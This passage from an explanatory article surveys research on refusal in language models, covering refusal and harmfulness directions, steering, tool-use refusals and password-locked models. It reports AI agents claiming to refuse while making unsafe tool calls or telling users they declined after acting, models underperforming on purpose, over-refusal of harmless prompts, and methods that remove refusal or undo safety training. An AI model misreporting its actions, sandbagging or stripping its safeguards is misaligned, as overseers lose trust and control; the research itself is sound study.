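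The same study shows how much a reasoning model's propensity to refuse can vary while its weights and the request stay fixed. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several replies for each chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than replies to the same prompt did overall. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two opening sentences could have nearly the same meaning, yet one led to compliance in almost every run and the other to refusal in every run. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference lies in its propensity to refuse.

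### Harm at one token, refusal at later ones

Gemma's warning about yoga makes it unclear whether the refusal direction represents refusal. The harmful instructions in the 2024 experiment were also the ones the models refused, so the difference in means mixed harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger". They also found that base models, which have had no safety training, show higher values along the direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

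To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. The researchers looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused much less when those formatting tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

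At each position, they checked whether the activations for these unusual cases were closer to those for refused harmful requests or those for accepted harmless ones.

| Request | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

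*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The last instruction token was the only position, among it and the neighbouring ones examined, where both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

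The researchers raise another possible explanation for the groupings at the end of the prompt. The later activations might still represent whether the request is harmful, and a model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged it as harmless by then. Ruling this out requires changing the activations.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, which is weak evidence of separation for the reasons given in the previous section. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so steering in ordinary conversation does not distinguish the two.

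The reply-inversion test makes the two directions predict different answers. The researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

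| Request | Edit | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Make a bomb | subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The unchanged "No" about the cake is the weakest evidence here, because a direction that did nothing would give the same answer. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request is more informative. If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the answer changed to "No". The direction seems to promote negative or refusing words whatever the question.

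It's less clear that the model's judgement of harm survives the push towards refusal, since a "No" isn't evidence of that judgement if the model would say it regardless. The effect is also only a tendency. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, an author replied to a question about a variant of the test that steering can give mixed outputs, with the model sometimes ignoring the added question and declining to answer.

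The harmfulness signal appears to influence refusal more than the reverse. Changing the harmfulness signal changes both the stated judgement of harm and the refusal, while changing the refusal signal changes the refusal but usually not the judgement of harmless requests. This is a single dissociation, not a double one, and it fits a process in which an assessment of harm feeds into a later decision about whether to refuse. The evidence also goes further than the work on tool calls, where Cheng and colleagues steered along the action direction but not along the direction for needing a tool.

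Training can also change whether a model refuses while leaving its assessment of harm largely intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the internal representation of harm barely changed. A classifier built on that representation can therefore catch requests that the model goes on to accept. Zhao and colleagues report that, on harmful prompts disguised by persuasive wording, the classifier was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

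None of this measures whether the model could do what the user asked. A model may correctly classify a request for malware as harmful and still be unable to write malware that runs. Recognising harm is a skill, but the model uses it to decide whether to help.

### Training the two signals to move together

If a model's assessment of harm can separate from its decision to refuse, a developer might want to tie them together. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first measures the separation at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 would conclude that the model does not distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

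Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal training, also affect the two signals differently. At layer 27, successful jailbreaks that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high. Jailbreaks that reworded the request lowered the harmfulness signal, and ones disguised as code lowered both. Once the model began to write a harmful reply, the harmfulness signal rose again, though more weakly for the jailbreaks disguised as code. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. A more cautious reading is that the activations distinguish harmful from harmless text, since the researchers built the direction for this signal by contrasting the two kinds of reply.

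Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the same measure for refusal at the formatting tokens. Training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target that both should reach. If m were 0.3, a prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1 would incur a loss of 0.2, all of it from the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive values of either measure. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its outputs on harmless ones close to the original.

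| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Mean capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

The models became more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, while their average score over five capability benchmarks hardly changed. Removing a direction cannot change propensity this selectively. Some individual scores changed more, with Qwen's coding score rising from 0.640 to 0.683 and its instruction-following score falling from 0.536 to 0.510. Because the training explicitly preserved ordinary outputs, the result shows that competence can be kept while propensity changes, but not that competence would be kept without that constraint.

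RepBend, a competing method in the same comparison, shows how a change in propensity can look like lost skill. It made Qwen refuse every harmless prompt in both tests of excessive refusal. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 0.76 and its GSM8K score fell only from 0.808 to 0.796, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.536 to 0.004 and its open-ended conversation score fell from 0.824 to 0.100. The last two scores probably fell because Qwen refused the prompts, not because it had lost the ability to follow instructions.

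HARC's protection is also easy to undo. Chua and colleagues report that further training on about 160 harmful examples breaks it. They suggest that confining the change to two directions preserves capability but also makes the change easier to reverse.

### Won't and can't

Most work on refusal uses dangerous requests, where the model declines something it may well be able to do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, with one covering requests that need abilities it lacks and the other covering requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two more cover requests that are incomplete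 or have no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound harmful and that models wrongly refuse.

For each kind of non-compliance, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between at least 32 prompts that called for it and as many harmless ones. The cosine similarities between the 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for inability and missing information formed another. Declining and being unable therefore look different in the activations, even when the replies begin with the same words.

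The effect of removing a safety direction supports the distinction. Refusals on safety prompts nearly disappeared, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained on the four sets about inability and missing information. How much the edit reduced refusals on those four sets depends on the rates before it. The researchers built their controlled test set so that the unedited models refused exactly half of the prompts that called for refusal. If the same balance applies to these four sets, the edit left most of their refusals in place, and sometimes all of them.

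Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this one. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had originally refused, removing the main safety direction eliminated only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. A contrast based on one kind of prompt probably captures much of that kind's subject matter, while a mixture averages the subjects out and leaves what the refusals have in common. The kinds therefore seem to share a large component, but how much refusal survives removing the safety direction depends heavily on which prompts define it.

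Steering gave simpler results. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma at high strength made it refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, up from half of each. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single shared control knob. Refusal rates this high would hide any differences between directions, so the comparison at lower strengths matters more. At those strengths, the researchers found the same trade-off, though the inability and missing-information directions saturated more gradually. The exception was in Qwen, where steering with the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%.

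The style of the refusal did change. Safety directions produced replies about danger or illegality. The direction for human-like requests produced replies stressing that the model is not human, and the one for unsupported requests produced replies saying that the task was impossible or that the model could not do it. Many of these replies were to harmless prompts that the unedited model had handled. Steering can thus make a model claim that it cannot do a task that it can do, much as steering away from tool calls made Qwen3-4B hesitate over a form it had just filled in.

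This also limits what we can learn about competence from the "can't" cluster. The researchers defined it using prompts labelled in the datasets as beyond a model's abilities, not tasks that these three models tried and failed. The directions may represent a learned habit of saying "I can't" to certain kinds of request, and suppressing that habit would not supply the missing ability. A text-only model that stopped declining to play music would probably pretend to play it, or do something useless, as the steered model did when it set the volume to 100.

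To find out why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some features were active in all kinds of refusal, but more were active in only one or a few. Steering with the average of ten features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. A language model labelled the shared features from examples, and some got labels about harm on one dataset and about limited capabilities on another. Either those features are involved in both "won't" and "can't" refusals, or the labels mostly describe the prompts they came from.

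### Many directions that control one behaviour

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* had already shown in 2025 that a model can have more than one refusal direction. Its method searched for directions by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to reduce a loss, rather than by averaging activations. The loss rewarded directions that produced refusals when added, stopped them when removed, and left answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

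Across seven models, removing a difference-in-means refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while removing a refusal direction found by the search lowered them by 3.1. Some of the apparent entanglement between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from imprecision in the difference-in-means direction. The rest may be real, or a better search might remove it too.

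The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but excludes (0.6, −0.8), because a negative coefficient could reverse part of the effect. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

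A cone could still represent a single mechanism, because its perpendicular basis vectors can influence each other through later layers. The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer:

cos(x, u) = cos(x after removing v, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x after removing u, v)

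They added a penalty for violating this condition and still found several directions that reduced refusals far more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once reduced refusals further, and removing four or more reduced them further than removing the single difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has several partly independent causes inside the model, although the search used the same target replies for every direction and may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

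If a model still declines after someone removes one refusal direction, that doesn't prove it is unable to comply, because other directions may be maintaining the refusal. It would also be useful to test whether a refusal direction is representationally independent of a direction that predicts success at a task. The published test compares refusal directions only with one another.

### The half of the dissociation that is missing

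In ordinary chat models, researchers can greatly change the propensity to refuse with little effect on general skills, which is half of a double dissociation. None of these experiments tried the other half, an edit that lowers competence at a task without making the model less willing to attempt it.

The benchmarks also don't measure how well a model does the tasks it used to refuse. They show that it can still do school mathematics after it stops refusing dangerous requests. The scores for its replies to those requests don't establish whether the replies are correct. Arditi and colleagues counted refusal phrases and used a classifier to detect unsafe content. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a score that rewards specific and convincing replies, so a fluent but wrong answer can score well.

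One of Arditi and colleagues' examples shows the difference between attempting a harmful task and being able to do it. After they removed the refusal direction from Gemma 7B and asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the model wrote a harmless one based on baking soda and citric acid, the usual ingredients of a bath bomb. A proper test of competence would use refused tasks with checkable answers, and compare the edited model with one that learned the same material but never learned to refuse. It would also need to cover actions, because a model that declines in conversation may behave differently when it has tools.

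## Refusal when the model has tools

Models often use tools to carry out harmful requests that they refuse in conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. With tools available, the models made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Changing the models' activations along the refusal direction mostly changed whether they called a tool, and seldom made the calls safer.

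### One request in three forms

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts come in triples that share the same intent. One prompt in each triple is ordinary chat with no tools, one comes with five tools for its domain, and one has the same tools and adds pressure or jailbreak-style framing. The tools do things like start a wire transfer, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. Each model received 384 harmful triples.

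Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, determine whether a call is unsafe. Each rule is a short program that checks the call's arguments. For example, a request for a patient's record is unsafe if it asks for protected health information, and other rules flag calls whose approval field is empty or reads "skip_approval". An empty field could be a careless mistake rather than a sign of willingness to break the rules, but the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools, so careless mistakes probably explain few of the violations.

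The main measure, conditioned divergence, is

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Divergence | Divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
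| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. The table implies that Qwen made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it had not refused, so its refusals in chat barely predicted what it would do with tools. Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused and 23% of those it had, so a fair amount of its caution carried over. System prompts with safety reminders lowered divergence in every model. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma but was still 39% in Qwen.

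### Whether a model acts, and how safely

Command R has the lowest divergence of the five models, which makes it look the safest, but every tool call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and on 40% of benign ones compared with Llama's 83%. Like an agent's success rate, the rate of unsafe calls is a product of two factors, here how often the model calls a tool (0.11) and how often those calls are unsafe (1.00). Command R's low rate therefore comes entirely from how seldom it acts. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised its divergence from 8% to 18%. Across the five models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call varied more (11% to 59%) than the share of those calls that were unsafe (73% to 100%).

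A model that can leave protected data out of a query may still include it because the user asked, so the safety of a tool call doesn't measure competence either.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same pattern in *Mind the GAP*, an earlier behavioural study of six frontier models from early 2026. They gave the models jailbreak scenarios in six regulated fields. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's advantage came mostly from making no calls at all, which it did in 74% of runs. When the prompt urged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, the share of runs in which it avoided forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50%, because it made about half as many calls. The reason for that drop is unknown. Among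 runs with a call, its rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

These low rates are partly due to the design. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the query, and in most fields any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so a model had few safe ways to act. Gupta and colleagues' rules allow more safe actions, since a model can query a record without asking for the protected part.

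Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure, GAP, also differs from conditioned divergence. It counts single runs in which the model makes a forbidden call and then refuses the request in its final message. Even with safety reminders, 219 such runs remained. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which it refused in words. The refusal comes after the call, so some of these models may have queried the data and then withheld it.

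That explanation doesn't cover every case. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, a user asks Gemma to pull a patient's record quietly. Gemma writes that it cannot do so without a proper access request and asks for the patient's ID, but in the same turn it makes a call with an invented ID and the option for protected information switched on. In another, Gemma writes that it has only simulated a call to fetch a privileged legal file and will not execute it, but the log contains a real call. A model could also produce this second transcript if it wrote the call as an illustration and did not represent that the surrounding program would run it. That would be a failure of competence, although it looks like a disposition to say one thing and do another.

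Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. They stress that behavioural evidence alone cannot confirm this.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause along the refusal direction, which they built in the usual way from harmful and benign chat prompts. They measured activation along this direction at the last token before the reply. When tools were present, average activation fell in all five models except Llama. Lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

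Llama had the highest AUC even though its average activation had not fallen. The signal can evidently help predict which requests lead to unsafe calls without explaining why tools make such calls possible. Since most calls on harmful requests were unsafe, a signal that predicted only whether the model would call a tool would also score well. In Command R, calling a tool and making an unsafe call were identical outcomes under ordinary tool prompts.

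The drop may not be specific to refusal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop along a harmfulness direction in eight models and compared it with the shifts along 400 random directions. In every model, the drop fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random shifts, so it was not unusually large. Adding tools changes the whole activation so much that it will shift somewhat along almost any direction.

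Patching is a better test of what the signal does. On 300 harmful prompts with tools, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activation's position along the refusal direction with its value from the matching chat prompt, then checked how this affected the unsafe tool calls.

| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
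| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

(Rounding makes some rows differ by a point.) Most reversals happened because the model stopped calling tools. Among the calls it still made after the patch, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Gemma's 90% is less impressive because the model had made only about 40 unsafe calls before the patch. Llama's 13% is unsurprising because its signal had not fallen on average, so the patch had little to restore.

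So the signal affects whether these models act, but even in them it explains only part of the failure. The rest could come from directions, layers or tokens that this patch didn't change. It would help to know how much the refusal direction overlaps with the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found, which also controls whether a call starts.

### Steering removes benign calls too

Gupta and colleagues pushed models along the refusal direction at several strengths to try to stop the unsafe calls. The table shows the strongest setting at which each model still wrote coherent text.

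| Model | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe share of calls on harmful requests | Benign requests with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 24% | 88% → 76% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 1% | 70% → 25% | 51% → 5% |
| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 96% → 88% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 77% → 78% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% → 2% | 67% → 80% | 93% → 12% |

In Mistral, Gemma and Llama, the steering that stops a model acting on harmful requests also removed 82% to 90% of calls on benign ones. This is evidence that the propensities to act on harmful and benign requests are entangled, but it leaves open whether steering damages competence. Gupta and colleagues treat any call on a benign request as completing the task, so their figures don't show whether the remaining calls were worse.

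Weaker steering was more selective. In Mistral, it cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% and left benign calls at about 51%. At the setting in the table, Command R still made nearly all its benign calls, but its written refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%.

Removing a refusal direction appears to have fewer side effects than adding one. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that models refused with harmful requests they carried out, then removed it at varying strengths. Refusal broke down at lower strengths when the models had tools than in conversation, and at those strengths the models still carried out benign tasks.

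### Directions that fail their own check

Some of the collateral damage may come from poor directions. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and benign prompts differed most, and only afterwards checked its direction against Arditi and colleagues' limit on side effects. That limit is a KL divergence below 0.1 between the next-word probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the direction (0 means no change). Only Command R's direction met it, at 0.04, though it reached 0.14 on the study's own benign prompts. The directions for the other models scored 0.25 (Mistral), 0.28 (Llama), 1.59 (Qwen) and 11.34 (Gemma). Qwen and Llama had acceptable directions at other layers, but Mistral and Gemma had none in the range the researchers searched.

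In chat, removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command R (from 68% to 33%), Mistral and Llama. But refusals of harmful requests rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen, and from 66% to 100% in Gemma after the researchers adjusted the direction to stop it garbling the text. It's therefore doubtful that "refusal direction" is the right name in those two models. The lost benign calls might reflect disruption from the intervention rather than a mechanism that refusal and tool use share, so the evidence of entanglement is suggestive at best.

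Llama's figures need particular care because its unsafe-call rate with no intervention is 29% in the main results but 45% to 61% in the samples for the internal experiments.

### The tools or the wording

The matched prompts differ in wording as well as in whether the model has tools. The chat versions never mention tools, while the versions with tools name them and often include instructions such as "use the patient record tool". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failure to the tools alone.

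Rodríguez and colleagues kept the text of each harmful request fixed and changed its surroundings in steps. They started from plain conversation, then added a system prompt describing an autonomous agent, then made the tools visible while still asking for an answer in prose, and finally told the model to act. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Told to act |
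|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

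The agent prompt had little effect by itself. Showing the model tools, without an instruction to use them, accounted for 35% to 88% of the total fall in refusals, so an instruction to act can't explain all of it. However, the scoring also changed, from a judge model identifying refusals in conversation to the researchers checking whether the model with tools called the relevant function.

A model without tools might also decline because it cannot do what the user asks. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count replies as refusals if they cited only missing tools or access, which made up 0.2% to 5.2% of replies to harmful requests in plain conversation. But the two Llama models gave no reason in 65% and 71% of replies, so when they just said "I can't", they could have been either unable or unwilling to help.

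A harmfulness direction from conversation still separated harmful from benign tool prompts, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But the harmfulness threshold for refusal was much higher with tools than in conversation, where the models refused even low-scoring requests. This resembles the misplaced cut-offs behind some gaps between what models know and what they answer, and it fits the view that tools change propensity while leaving much of the recognition of harm intact.

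The same researchers also scored how well models perform harmful tasks once they attempt them, which the chat experiments did not measure. In longer runs with working tools, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32% of tasks and Qwen3-8B refused 34%. Among runs in which the model called the harmful tool, Llama met every criterion in 5.9% and Qwen in 52.8%. Two models with nearly equal propensity can therefore differ ninefold in success. However, each model chose which tasks to attempt, so the two success rates may cover different tasks. A difference between models also doesn't show that competence and propensity separate inside either one.

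### Why the cosines disagree

Zhao and colleagues concluded that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and found a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. But Gupta and colleagues report cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 between a direction contrasting harmful with benign requests and one contrasting refused with accepted harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise found cosines that were 76% to 97% of the maximum possible given the noise in their estimates.

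The findings conflict mostly because the groups took their measurements at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness and refusal directions at separate tokens, while the two tool studies read both at the final token before the reply, where Zhao's group had found refusal but not harmfulness. If Zhao's account is right, Gupta and colleagues compared two versions of the refusal direction, so we would expect a high cosine similarity.

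Depth doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues took their directions from 81% to 84% of the way through each model. Chua and colleagues, who also used two separate tokens, found that harmfulness and refusal were well separated at that depth in Llama-3.1-8B.

The labels may also raise the cosine. Models probably refuse the most blatant requests and accept milder ones, so a contrast between refused and accepted requests partly measures how harmful the requests are. Two directions with a cosine of 0.69 are also not interchangeable, since about 52% of each one's squared length (1 − 0.69²) is orthogonal to the other.

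Steering experiments would be more informative than measuring another angle between directions. Neither tool study repeated the reply-inversion test, which could show whether steering towards refusal stops a tool call without changing the model's stated judgement of harm. The harmfulness direction would need to come from requests similar to those being tested, because Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction does.

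### Knowing when to leave a task undone

An agent should also hold back from some well-meant requests, such as those with a missing detail or contradictory instructions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single respect that makes acting wrong. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero.

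Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs, the most of the 17 models, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on more of the tasks it should have done (90.5%, against 76.5% for Claude), but Claude held back on more of the others (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). The averages over all models were 80.6% for acting correctly and 59.1% for holding back.

Within each model, Liu and colleagues correlated success on the two halves of a pair. The correlation averaged −0.10, and they conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, but the scoring weakens that conclusion. An agent passes the task it should do mainly by carrying out the required actions, however well it does the rest, so the score reflects readiness to act as well as skill. An agent that is readier to act on some pairs than on others will tend to pass one half and fail the other,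 which by itself produces a negative correlation.

Open-weight and closed models acted correctly at similar rates (81.2% and 79.6%), but the closed models abstained correctly more often (62.4% against 53.1%). Readiness to act therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and some models seem better at telling tasks that call for action from those that call for abstaining.

On tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures to abstain happened after that reason had appeared in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined.

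## How much training it takes to bring back a withheld skill

Removing a refusal direction makes a model comply, but researchers rarely know how well it could have done the task before. They can avoid this problem in training experiments by measuring a skill before making the model withhold it. If a little training then brings the skill back, this suggests that only propensity had changed, provided that the same training would not have taught the skill to a model that never had it.

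### Hiding a skill on purpose

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose hidden skill they could measure at any time. They started with a strong model and a weak one, and collected answers from both to the same problems. They then fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on the combined set

{(problem, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + problem + password, strong answer)}

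so that it answered well with the password and badly without it. For coding, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was the much smaller Pythia-1B. The password was an ordinary sentence telling the reader that the problem was special. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained some other irrelevant phrase, which stopped the model from treating any odd sentence as the password.

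Testing the finished model with the password gives a ceiling, and testing it without gives a floor. Any method of elicitation that doesn't use the password can then be scored by the share of the gap it closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises its score without the password to 50% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. We don't know the highest score an ordinary low-scoring model could reach, so we can't tell how much a failed method has missed.

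Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the skill, such as one containing a French–English dictionary when the test is to translate single words. Tests that use training need a similar limit, because enough training can teach a model almost any skill.

### How few demonstrations it took

The researchers hid four skills: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written response gives the model more information than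 a single letter does, and is harder to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of the skill returned. Training on answers from Llama-7B, which performed below the level of the hidden skill, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but left them short of the ceiling, however many answers the researchers used. On the bug explanations, even training on the reference answers left a large gap, but training on the strong model's answers nearly closed it. A plateau during training may therefore reflect the quality of the examples rather than the limit of the model's competence.

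Training on demonstrations from one domain usually unlocked others. In mathematics, examples from one group of topics or one level of difficulty restored performance on the rest. Transfer between MMLU subjects was more variable. The researchers also locked one model on both coding and mathematics, and training it on either raised its accuracy on both. This is the study's best evidence that the training unlocked skills instead of teaching them, since a few hundred C++ programs contain very little about competition mathematics.

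Training on the weak model's answers supports the same conclusion. It slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks even though those answers did not demonstrate the hidden skill, presumably because the training disrupted the lock. The models also withheld their skill on subjects absent from the locking data, which suggests that they had learned a fairly general tendency to underperform.

Two features of the design probably made recovery easier than it would be elsewhere. The researchers had usually trained the strong model on the task shortly before hiding its skill, so the skill may have been unusually easy to bring back. They had also added the lock to a model that was already trained. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter transformers, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

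### When rewards alone fail

When a model is more skilled than its developers, they may have no good demonstrations to train it on but may still be able to check whether an answer is right. They can then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and trains it towards the better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version called expert iteration, in which they sampled 640 solutions from the locked model, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times.

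Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. If a locked model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The reward gives training nothing to reinforce unless at least one attempt succeeds. In 640 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.8% if the model succeeds on 1 in 100 attempts on average, but only 0.6% if it succeeds on 1 in 100,000.

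The researchers also locked models to produce random tokens instead of weak answers, and reinforcement learning then failed. These models had comparable hidden skill but never showed any of it. The success of reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on propensity, and a flat reward curve is weak evidence that a model lacks competence. A short round of fine-tuning on medium-quality answers often helped, because it gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

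*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reinforcement learning failed to restore some withheld skills, but fine-tuning on good examples brought them back within about 10 to 100 steps.

### Recovery without any training

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of bringing back hidden skills in password-locked models and in "circuit-broken" models, whose locks reroute their activations. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study found that prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden performance, that adding a steering vector failed, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

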